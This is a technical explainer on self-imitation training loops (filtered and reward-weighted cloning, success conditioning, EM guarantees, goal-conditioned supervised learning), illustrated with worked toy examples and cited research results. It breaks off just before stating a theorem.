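# Self-imitation loops: when training a model on its own successes becomes reinforcement learning

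## Imitation, conditioning on success, and the limits of fixed data

A self-imitation loop trains a model on its own successful behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program picks out the attempts that worked, and the model learns to imitate them before it makes the next batch. Developers have used versions of this on language models, game-playing programs and robots. Every training step is imitation, a kind of supervised learning in which the data contain an output to copy and training makes that output more probable. The loop as a whole, though, starts to behave like reinforcement learning, where the data contain only a reward. A reward shows how well an action turned out, but not which action would have been best.

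### Learning from a record of mornings

A commuter has to catch the 8:30 train. At her front door she can choose the bus or the bicycle, and she makes further choices on the way. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as 0.8 for the bus and 0.2 for the bicycle at the front door. In the systems this report covers, the policy is usually a neural network. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or sometimes the whole answer. A trajectory is one complete record of situations and actions, here one morning from front door to platform. The return is the total reward collected over a trajectory. A video game gives points along the way, but the commuter's return is 1 if she catches her train and 0 if she misses it.

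Suppose a commuter has recorded how she got to the station on a hundred mornings. She took the bus on 80 of them and caught her train on 40 of those. She cycled on the other 20 and caught it on 18. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning that makes recorded actions more probable. A network that clones all hundred mornings will recommend the bus 80% of the time, and anyone who follows it will catch the train about 58% of the time, as she did. Policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning, do not need her records. The current policy makes its own attempts, and training uses the rewards from them to estimate which changes to the action probabilities would raise expected reward, then shifts the probabilities in that direction.

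### Asking a predictor for a good result

Imitation can also use the results in the notebook. During training, the network receives both the situation and the outcome ("front door, caught the train") and learns to predict the action. Afterwards, the user enters the result she wants. Such a network is a conditioned policy. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on commands such as a certain total reward within a certain number of steps. It notes that counting would be enough if the record were small enough. The commuter caught her train on 58 mornings and took the bicycle on 18 of them, so a network conditioned on success should recommend the bicycle with probability 18/58, or 31%, compared with 20% for plain cloning.

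The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. Write π₀ for the policy that produced the records, s for the situation and a for the action:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The conditioned policy π₊ gives each action its old probability times the chance of success after that action, divided by the overall chance of success. For the bicycle this gives 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.58 = 0.31. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same expression for any requested return. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that filtered behaviour cloning, which clones only successful trajectories, has the same target π₊. The chance of success after an action assumes that everything after it continues as it did in the records.

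*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed data with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model predicts actions from past situations and the return still to be collected. After training only on random walks through a graph, it produced shortest paths when prompted for the highest return. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that, of the requested returns, the model needs only the latest to predict an action.

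Conditioning a policy on a higher return does not always produce a higher return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward slightly below 1 and a gamble that rarely gives exactly 1 and otherwise gives 0. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the gamble, because only the gamble produced that return.

### Three limits

Plain imitation performs about as well as the average of the data it copies, though it can do better or worse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on chess transcripts and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. It did so through low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable move more strongly than the players did and so averages out their individual blunders. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call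 this effect skill denoising and add two more, skill selection and skill generalization. But denoising helps only where the most common choice is the good one. The commuter usually takes the bus, so a low-temperature copy of her would take it every day and catch the train 50% of the time, which is worse than her own record.

A model trained by imitation can also perform worse than the people it imitates if they knew something that the records leave out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who buys or sells on private information and always profits. A model trained on the trades alone learns to predict a profit whether it buys or sells, so it picks at random and loses half the time.

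Conditioning on success improves on the average behaviour in the data, but one round with fixed data improves the policy only by a bounded amount, called the one-round limit. The commuter's new policy catches the train 62.4% of the time, up from 58%, although cycling every day would give 90%. Russo found that, for a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rates across actions, weighted by how often the old policy takes each, divided by the square of the average success rate. For the commuter, this is 0.0256 / 0.3364, or 7.6%, which matches the rise from 58% to 62.4%. Over several decisions, the gain from each situation is at least this large, and exact conditioning never makes the policy worse. The gain is small when the actions have similar success rates. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, each chosen half the time, one round closes 1%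 of the gap to the best policy.

Large differences in how well actions work do not guarantee a good policy either. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider an old policy that nearly always takes a bad action and very rarely a good one. Suppose the good action makes up 1% of attempts and succeeds 99% of the time, while the bad action makes up the rest and succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so the policy conditioned on success takes the bad action half the time.

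The assumption about what happens after the action causes further errors. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three rounds in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, so a policy conditioned on winning opens with a heart two thirds of the time. It should always open with a diamond, because it would then play the remaining rounds perfectly and win. It doesn't, because the formula evaluates the opening move based on how the random players continued.

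In both cases, the problem arises only when the outcome depends partly on chance. Where an action always has the same consequence, exact conditioning on success needs only one round, since a path that worked once will work again. Text generation looks like such a case, because each token is added to the ones before it. In practice, however, the network has to answer questions that were not in the record, and the record may contain too few trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a task with deterministic transitions where the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, because the record must contain a complete trajectory that is good enough. Reinforcement learning methods that combine pieces of different trajectories into a plan avoid this.

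The support limit is that selection cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. A policy's support is the set of actions it gives nonzero probability. Suppose a footpath behind the allotments would get the commuter to the station on time every day, but she has never taken it. Its old probability is zero, and multiplying zero by any chance of success gives zero, so the update leaves it there. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove for a broad class of problems that repeating the update indefinitely leads to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy supports.

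The support limit applies strictly to selection but only loosely to training a neural network. A language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so what matters is whether the answer turns up in sampling. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance per sample has about a 1% chance of appearing among ten thousand samples. Networks also generalise. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and should be able to infer that hitting it harder than it has so far will make the ball move faster.

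### Scoring well and being goal-directed

A policy is goal-directed, in the sense used here, if it chooses actions for their effect on the result and changes them when the route to the result changes. A high score is not enough to show this, because habit can also succeed. The first condition follows *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), which takes from psychology the idea that goal-directed behaviour, unlike habit, "selects actions according to their outcomes". The second comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects on the world. Its counterexample is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

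*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of something close to this. It scores a system by how much better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising some goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. In a grid-world experiment, the best policy's score fell as the target area grew, because many policies do well at an easy goal and success is therefore weak evidence of aiming at it. However, the measure covers only situations in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as in Kenton's work, may distinguish true goals from their accidental correlates, which is the reason for keeping the second half of the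 definition.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because a system may fail for lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with what its measured abilities would allow. Most language models of early 2025 could estimate the height of a block reasonably well from noisy measurements, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small mazes to a goal square. They found no significant change in performance when they rotated or mirrored the mazes or swapped start and goal. But when they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. A policy can evidently keep pursuing a goal when the layout changes, yet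 show something like habit when an irrelevant object is added.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internals. That may well be right about goal-directedness as a single overall quantity. The working definition needs only a narrower test, in which we name a result, change how it can be reached, and check whether the model's actions change accordingly.

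The result of the test depends on which system is tested. Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. If the bus company changes its timetable, a training procedure that keeps collecting data each morning will eventually recommend something else, but a network frozen last month won't unless the timetable is among its inputs and it has learned to use it.

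### Closing the loop

All three limits concern records that somebody else produced, or that the policy produced once. A self-imitation loop keeps replacing those records. The current policy generates a batch of trajectories, and the loop selects those that pass a test of success, weights trajectories by their return, or relabels them. Hindsight relabelling records the result a trajectory actually reached as if it had been the one requested, so a morning on which the commuter missed the 8:30 and caught the 8:45 becomes an example of how to catch the 8:45. The network imitates the resulting data, and the cycle repeats with the new policy. Srivastava and colleagues already used a procedure of this form in 2019. It kept the best trajectories so far, trained on them, and set the next round's command at or somewhat above their average return.

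After the first round, the data come from the new policy. The commuter's second notebook would contain 31 mornings on the bicycle instead of 20. In the card game, an opening diamond now leads to a certain win because the policy that plays the rest of the game has changed, and the next round of conditioning will weight that opening by its new chance of winning. Policy improvement, meaning a new policy with a higher expected return than the old one, can then build on earlier improvement. Which of the three limits does this remove, and does it make the policy goal-directed or only better at its training task?

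## Reward-weighted and filtered cloning

The simplest self-imitation loop clones each trajectory with a weight proportional to its return. A trajectory that earned 2 points counts twice as much in training as one that earned 1, and a trajectory that earned nothing is ignored. Researchers call this reward-weighted regression. When every return is 0 or 1, the weighting only removes the trajectories that earned 0, so the procedure becomes repeated filtered behaviour cloning.

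The method is much older than the language models developers now train with it. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton proposed in 1989. It multiplies the probability of each action by the ratio of the average reward after that action to the average reward overall. They showed that under some conditions this update is certain to raise the mean return, even when it changes the policy's parameters a great deal. An ordinary policy gradient step has this guarantee only if it is small, because the gradient only describes how the return changes close to the current policy.

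Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, generalised the method for robots. Most reinforcement learning algorithms of the time were too slow for a robot that learns while it moves, could not handle complex robots, or had to try random policies, which is not feasible on a physical machine. Peters and Schaal turned the problem into regression, which fits a function to data, and used the rewards as weights.

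### Why each round raises the expected return

The guarantee comes from expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977 for fitting models when part of the data is hidden. EM alternates between an E-step, which fills in the hidden part using the current model, and an M-step, which refits the model to the completed data. In reinforcement learning, the hidden part is what a successful trajectory looks like.

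Write p_θ(τ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces the trajectory τ, and R(τ) for its return, which must not be negative. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. EM replaces J with a function that is easier to maximise and never exceeds log J. To build it, take any distribution q that covers the trajectories with positive return, then multiply and divide by q:

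log J(θ) = log Σ q(τ) × [p_θ(τ) R(τ) / q(τ)]

The sum is now an average under q. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. (The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural logarithm is 1.61, while their logarithms average 1.10.) Therefore

log J(θ) ≥ Σ q(τ) log [p_θ(τ) R(τ) / q(τ)] = F(q, θ)

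The E-step holds the policy fixed at its current parameters θ_k and chooses q so that the gap disappears. This happens when the expression in brackets is the same for every trajectory, which gives

q_k(τ) = p_θk(τ) R(τ) / J(θ_k)

Sampling trajectories from the current policy and weighting them by their returns approximates this distribution, so there is no need to calculate it directly. If returns are 0 or 1, q_k is the distribution of the current policy's successful trajectories, so the E-step consists only of deleting the failures.

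The M-step holds q_k fixed and changes θ to raise F. Only one part of F depends on θ:

Σ q_k(τ) log p_θ(τ)

This is the weighted log-likelihood of the data, which behaviour cloning maximises. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the world responds to each action, but the logarithm puts those responses in separate terms that do not depend on θ. So the commuter's network needs no model of the traffic to make her recorded choices more probable.

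Putting the steps together gives

log J(θ_{k+1}) ≥ F(q_k, θ_{k+1}) ≥ F(q_k, θ_k) = log J(θ_k)

so the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's. The M-step does not need to find the best possible parameters, because any rise in F is enough. With a finite batch, however, training raises only an estimate of F. A network that memorises a few lucky trajectories can raise the estimate while F itself falls.

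*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) presents reinforcement learning as improving the data and the policy in turn. This is an alternative to the more common descriptions of reinforcement learning as gradient optimisation or dynamic programming.

### Three answers over several rounds

Suppose an internet provider's chatbot gives customers with a slow connection one of three answers. It tells 90% of them to restart the router, which solves the problem 10% of the time. It tells 9% to update the software, which works half the time, and 1% to replace a cable, which works 90% of the time. Overall, the chatbot solves 14.4% of cases. The developers keep the successful conversations, train the chatbot to imitate them exactly, and repeat.

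| Rounds completed | Restart (works 10%) | Update (works 50%) | New cable (works 90%) | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 31.25% | 6.25% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 56.8% | 20.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 57.9% | 37.5% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 45.8% | 53.4% | 71.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by its success rate and rescales the results to add up to 1. After k rounds, the policy is

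π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) × r(a)^k

where π₀(a) is the answer's starting probability and r(a) is its success rate. The cable gains on the restart by a factor of 9 per round and on the update by a factor of 1.8, so its advantage eventually outweighs any head start. Expected success tends to 90%, the success rate of the best answer. Plain imitation would have stayed at 14.4%, and one round of filtering stops at 27.5%, so in this example the loop removes both the average-data limit and the one-round limit.

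It can take a while, though. The software update is a mediocre answer, but it becomes more common for three rounds because it starts out nine times as likely as the cable. If developers stopped after those rounds, their chatbot would recommend the update more often than any other answer.

The support limit remains, since an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A finite batch can also reduce other answers to zero. Successful cable conversations make up 0.9% of the original chatbot's output, so a first batch of 100 conversations has about a 40% chance of containing none. If the policy is a simple table of probabilities, exact cloning then sets the cable's probability to zero, and later rounds cannot restore it. With 1,000 conversations, the chance of containing none falls to about 1 in 8,000.

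### The same direction as the policy gradient

Filtered cloning looks different from a policy gradient method, yet with 0/1 rewards and fresh samples both begin by changing the policy in the same direction. The policy gradient for an answer y sampled from the current policy π_θ is

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)]

Here ∇ log π_θ(y) is the change to the parameters that most quickly makes the answer more probable, and E is the average over samples. A failure has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing. A success has a reward of 1 and contributes exactly what a cloning step on that answer would contribute. If the developers average the cloning gradient over the successes alone, they get

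∇J(θ) / J(θ)

which points the same way and is longer by a factor of 1/J.

In the chatbot example, suppose the policy stores one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The policy gradient for the restart, update and cable scores is −0.0396, +0.0320 and +0.0076. The cloning gradient is −0.275, +0.2225 and +0.0525, which is 6.94 (1/0.144) times as large in each case. The restart score falls even though most of the cloned conversations recommend restarting. Restart recommendations make up 62.5% of the successes but 90% of the chatbot's current answers, and raising the probabilities of the other answers lowers the probability of restarting. Many policy gradient methods also directly lower the probability of failed samples, which cloning cannot do.

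With more than one question, the match depends on how the developers build the dataset. If they pool every success, the cloning gradient still points in the same direction as the policy gradient of average success. If they keep the same number of successes for every question, hard questions count for more. The weight of a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time, relative to one it answers correctly half the time, is then 50 times what it would be under the policy gradient.

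The equivalence also holds only for the first training step on a batch, because after that the policy has changed but the data have not. If the developers keep training the chatbot on its first batch, it stops improving at the 27.5% policy, where it already reproduces the successful conversations and the cloning gradient is zero. The policy gradient at that point is more than twice as large as it was at the start, and it still points away from the restart and towards the better answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which develops a method for training language models on older samples, similarly argues that fine-tuning on successes alone, without negative examples, tends to keep the policy close to the source of the data, which limits how far it can improve before the model has to generate new samples.

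A loop that takes one small step per batch is therefore doing policy gradient ascent, and a loop that trains to convergence on each batch is doing EM. Most practical systems fall between the two. They can still improve with every batch, but the number of training steps on old data determines how closely they follow the gradient.

The connection is weaker still when the successful answers come from somebody else. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to clone example answers, as if the model had sampled the answers itself. The result is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 only for an exact match with the example. Each match is also weighted by 1/π_θ(y), the inverse of the model's probability of producing that answer, so an example that the model would produce 1% of the time has a weight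 of 100. This weight doesn't appear when a model clones its own successes, because an answer that it gives 1% of the time also makes up only 1% of its samples. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as a degenerate kind of reinforcement learning with extremely sparse rewards and high variance.

### When the loop reaches the best policy

EM guarantees that expected return does not fall from round to round, but the process could still stop at a policy that is merely better than its neighbours. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, settled when it does not. They first derived the exact result of one round:

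π_{n+1}(a | s) = π_n(a | s) × Q_n(s, a) / V_n(s)

Q_n(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and following the current policy from then on, and V_n(s) is the expected return from s under that policy. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the update is the formula for conditioning on success from the previous section. They proved that the update never lowers the expected return from any situation, and that it raises it wherever the actions the policy takes differ in expected return. Repeating the update indefinitely leads to an optimal policy.

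The theorem holds under strict conditions. The proof uses no function approximation, so training must be able to set the action probabilities in each situation independently, which a neural network cannot do. It also uses the true values of Q and V, which in practice would take unlimited samples to estimate exactly. The starting policy must give every action a positive probability, and each round must use data from the current policy only. Rewards must be strictly positive, although Štrupl and colleagues treat rewards of zero separately in an appendix. For continuous movements, such as a robot's, the theorem also requires closed and bounded sets of situations and actions, and rewards and dynamics that vary continuously. Štrupl and colleagues designed their demonstration, a small grid world of four rooms, to meet the main conditions. They calculated the values with Bellman updates, which compute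 expected returns from known rules, and the policy converged smoothly to the optimum from 100 random starting points.

The card game from the previous section shows why repetition matters when there are several decisions. In that game, three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Random players win 37.5% of their games. One round of filtering reduces diamond openings from a half to a third, but it also removes every mistake after a diamond opening, so that opening then always wins. Further rounds reverse that drop, raising the probability of a diamond opening to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the overall win rate rises from 66.7% after the first round to 75%, 83.3% and 90%.

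The correction requires enough samples. Suppose the game requires ten diamonds in a row. The first round of exact filtering then cuts the probability of opening with a diamond from 50% to 0.4%, and it takes eight more rounds to get back to 50%. In a real batch of 100 random games, there is only about a 9% chance that any game has ten diamonds in a row. If none does, every winning game opens with a heart, and a table of probabilities cloned from those games will give opening with a diamond zero probability in every later round. The theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes that every possibility appears in the data in its exact proportion.

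Convergence can also be slow. For a finite number of situations and actions, Štrupl and colleagues proved that the error falls at least as fast as a fixed percentage per round, and gave an example in which it falls no faster. The percentage depends on how close the second-best action is to the best. In a single decision, if the second-best action succeeds 99% as often as the best, it takes 69 rounds to halve the odds of choosing the second-best action over the best.

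Negative rewards are also a problem because the EM derivation does not allow trajectories to have negative weights. Developers can make every reward positive by adding a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but slows the loop. If the chatbot received 2 points for a success and 1 for a failure, the first round would raise its success rate from 14.4% to only 16.0%, because failures would make up most of the training data. Policy gradient methods avoid this slowdown because the added constant does not change their expected gradient.

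Another common solution is to use an exponential of the return as the weight. Štrupl and colleagues show that such nonlinear transformations can change which policy is best, contrary to a claim in the earlier literature. For example, a plan that always returns 1 has a higher average return than a gamble that returns 2 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise (1 against 0.8). With weights of e^R, however, the plan's average weight is 2.72 and the gamble's is 3.56, so the loop converges to the gamble. Keeping only trajectories with a return above 1.5 would have the same effect, because the loop then maximises the chance of passing the filter.

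Advantage-weighted regression, which Peng and colleagues introduced in its deep-network form in 2019, allows some of this distortion in exchange for speed and the ability to learn from older data. It weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, which is how much better the return was than expected from that situation, so adding a constant to every return makes no difference. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights rise with advantage. Dividing returns by 5 before taking the exponential would restore the preference for the safe plan in the example above, but by only about 2% per round.

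Self-imitation learning, which Oh and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a filter instead. It stores past trajectories and clones an action only if the return that followed was higher than the current estimate for that state, weighting the action by the difference. Because the trajectories are stored, the agent can learn from a rare success many times without having to repeat it. An ordinary policy gradient method runs alongside the cloning.

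### Fine-tuning on one batch of curated data

Many developers clone successful answers once and never close the loop. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much reinforcement learning remains in that case. Call the source of the data π_ref. It may be a person, another model or an earlier version of the same one. The expected return of the new policy is an average over the source's trajectories, provided that each is weighted by how much more probable the new policy makes it:

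J(θ) = E_ref[(p_θ(τ) / π_ref(τ)) × R(τ)]

Since x is never less than 1 + log x,

J(θ) ≥ E_ref[R(τ) × (1 + log(p_θ(τ) / π_ref(τ)))]

When returns are 0 or 1, fine-tuning on only the successful trajectories maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, because their log-likelihood is the only part of the bound that depends on the policy parameters θ. The bound equals the objective when the policy matches the one that generated the data, and it loosens as the policy moves away from that one.

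After one round of cloning, the chatbot's real success rate is 27.5%, while the bound has risen only to 18.4%. A chatbot that always recommended a new cable would succeed 90% of the time, but its bound is minus infinity because some customers in the data solved their problem with a restart, which this chatbot would never recommend. Maximising the bound can't lead to the best policy because it requires the chatbot to keep imitating every answer that ever worked. A self-imitation loop avoids this by making the current policy the new source in each round, so that the bound is exact again at the start of the round. Qin and Springenberg interpret ReST, a family of such loops for language models, in this way.

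Their own fix keeps the old data but weights each successful trajectory by q(τ)/π_ref(τ), where q is a slightly delayed copy of the policy in training. The bound becomes tight as q approaches the policy. In their example, one lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, another gives it every time, and the data comes from a policy that pulls each equally often. Filtered cloning learns to pull the better lever two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6, while the weighted version learns to pull it every time.

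Training only on successes can recover this information because π_ref records how often the source tried each action, including the attempts that failed. In the chatbot example, one round of cloning multiplied the cable's probability by 6.25, the update's by 3.47 and the restart's by 0.69. Weighting the original successes by these ratios gives exactly the table's result for the second round, with 49.1% expected success, without any new conversations. With exact weights, the method can imitate further rounds of the loop.

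Reweighting cannot add trajectories that the first batch lacked, and each further round it simulates depends on fewer of the trajectories in that batch. Each weight is also a product over the steps of a trajectory, so the weights can become enormous for long answers. Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them, which keeps training stable but loosens the bound.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from a Gemini model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, the weighted version solved 66.7% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of three problems. The weighted version also scored 64.1% against 60.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the two were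 nearly equal on an easier mathematics test.

This result is also only loosely connected to the theory. Qin and Springenberg did not have access to Gemini's probabilities for its own traces, so they used the untrained Qwen model as π_ref. The weights therefore measure how far training has already raised the probability of a trace, which is not the correction the derivation requires. The method may have worked for another reason, such as giving less influence to traces that were hard for the model to fit.

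Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, later found that importance weighting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a different set of long mathematical solutions. Importance weighting raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 11.3% to 17.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 22.1%. On AIME 2025, importance weighting scored 20.3% and ordinary fine-tuning 23.0%. Importance weighting also did more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. That score fell from 73.9 to 43.9, compared with 54.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhu, Xie and colleagues weighted each token separately. Qin and Springenberg mainly weighted whole answers, and their own per-token version was weaker, at 63.3% on AIME 2024. Still, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning evidently depends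 on the model, the data and the details of the weights.

Wu and colleagues propose a different correction, dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's training signal by the probability the model already gives that token. This cancels the extra weight of 1/π_θ. Across five mathematics benchmarks, dynamic fine-tuning raised the average score of the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9 to 31.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0. But Zhu, Xie and colleagues measured only 10.7% on AIME 2024 with dynamic fine-tuning, slightly below the untrained model.

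The chatbot example illustrates one possible reason why such a correction may fail. When applied to whole answers, dynamic fine-tuning maximises the chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen example. In the first batch of successful conversations, 62.5% recommend a restart, so the best way to match them is to recommend a restart every time, which would lower the success rate to 10%. The method removes the excessive weight on rare examples, but it favours the most common successful answer, which may be common only because the source gave it so often.

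In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that dynamic fine-tuning with 10,000 training examples beat ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics by 27.8 to 16.7. On medical questions, with a different model, it scored 29.2, below both ordinary fine-tuning at 33.4 and the untrained model at 31.4. They attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which training concentrates on examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and therefore on an ever smaller part of the data. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the medical score to 42.0 and kept the mathematical gains. In this kind of loop, the model's own confidence determines the weights without any new evidence about success, and confidence can grow even if the answers don't improve.

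### Filtered cloning for robots

In robotics, the benefit of filtering depends on how mixed the data are. Qin and Springenberg compared methods on recordings of simulated robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which 100 is roughly expert level. One set of recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent's training run, so it contained many poor attempts. On this set, cloning only the best tenth of the recordings instead of all of them raised the score from 18.1 to 75.9 for a one-legged hopping robot, from 26.0 to 62.5 for a two-legged walker, and from 36.6 to 40.6 for a running robot called the half-cheetah. The best of the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison, which also learned from fixed recordings, scored 95.0, 81.8 and 45.5.

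These experiments used a single round. Filtering closed most of the gap on the hopper, but estimating the value of individual actions still did better on all three robots. Combining the importance weights with heavier weighting of the better trajectories within the best tenth raised the hopper's score to 85.0 and the walker's to 75.8. Reward-weighted regression is still used for newer kinds of robot policy. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Pfrommer and colleagues used it to train flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into a movement in a series of small steps.

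A strict filter can leave too little to learn from. In another of Qin and Springenberg's experiments, a simulated robot arm had to operate several objects in a kitchen in a set order. Cloning a full set of successful demonstrations scored 62.5. Cloning only the top 5% scored 28.9, because there were too few trajectories to learn the task. Training first on a larger set of mostly incomplete attempts and then on the top 5% raised the score to 45.6, and adding quality and importance weights raised it to 61.8. The incomplete attempts evidently contained useful movements. A filter for success would have discarded most of them, whereas hindsight relabelling keeps such attempts in the data.

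## Goal-conditioned supervised learning and its lower bound

Filtered cloning has nothing to copy until the policy succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates the problem with a row of zeros and ones that an agent must turn into a target row by flipping one digit at a time. A row of 40 digits has about a trillion settings, so random flipping practically never produces the target. Standard reinforcement learning fails on longer rows because every attempt earns the same reward. But each attempt is still an example of how to reach the row it ended on.

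Hindsight relabelling, which Kaelbling described in 1993, makes use of this. The 2017 method replays each attempt both with its original goal and with a goal it actually reached, and uses the resulting rewards to learn how valuable each action is. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which skips learning these values and trains the policy to imitate the relabelled attempts directly. If a robot arm tries to push a block to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle, the record is still a correct demonstration of pushing a block to the middle.

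### From one attempt to 1,225 examples

GCSL trains a conditioned policy π(a | s, g, h). This is the probability of action a in state s when the agent should be in state g exactly h steps later. A state describes the situation, for example the positions of the arm and the block, and every goal is itself a state. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an untrained policy and an empty dataset.
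2. Draw a goal g from p(g), the distribution of goals the agent should learn to reach, and let the current policy pursue it for T steps.
3. Record the states and actions along the way.
4. For every pair of time steps t and t + h, add a training example. Its input is the state s_t, the goal s_{t+h} and the number of steps h, and its output is the recorded action a_t.
5. Train the policy on the whole dataset, including the examples from earlier rounds, to make the recorded actions more probable.
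6. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

A 50-step trajectory contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 such pairs. They are far from independent, since they contain only 49 different actions, each paired with every later state. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues stored whole trajectories and drew the pairs at random during training.

The goal given to the policy in step 2 appears in these examples only if the agent happened to reach it. It affects the data only by influencing where the agent goes. If the policy ignores the goal and goes somewhere else, the training data do not show the failure.

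### Being there at the end

The objective is the probability that the agent is at the goal at the last step, averaged over goals:

J(π) = E_{g∼p(g)} [P_π(s_T = g)]

Relabelling fits this objective because the objective doesn't depend on the route. A robot that wanders around a room for 50 steps and ends up at the window has fully achieved the goal of being at the window at step 50. If the objective were to get there as quickly as possible, the same trajectory would be a poor demonstration, because a policy that cloned it would learn the detours.

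In *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found such detours when they trained GCSL on random movements of a point in a plane. Ghosh and colleagues, however, trained policies that took fairly direct routes. They attribute this to using one network for all horizons, which makes the policy's behaviour roughly consistent over time.

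Yang and colleagues propose multiplying each example's weight by γ^h, where h is the number of steps in the route and γ is slightly below 1, so that shorter routes count for more. With γ = 0.98, this factor is 0.82 for a 10-step route and 0.45 for a 40-step route. They prove that the weighted objective gives a tighter lower bound than the unweighted one. This is a weak argument for the weights, because log probabilities are negative and moving them closer to zero automatically raises the bound. The experiment is better evidence, because their full method learned the direct route from the same random data. That method also gives more weight to actions with a high estimated advantage.

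### Theorem 3.1

For the proof, Ghosh and colleagues assume that a single policy, π_old, collected all the trajectories and that relabelling uses only the final state. Cloning then maximises

J_GCSL(π) = E_{τ∼π_old} [Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, s_T, T − t)]

which is the average log-probability of the recorded actions, given the state that the trajectory actually reached. Theorem 3.1 relates this to the true objective:

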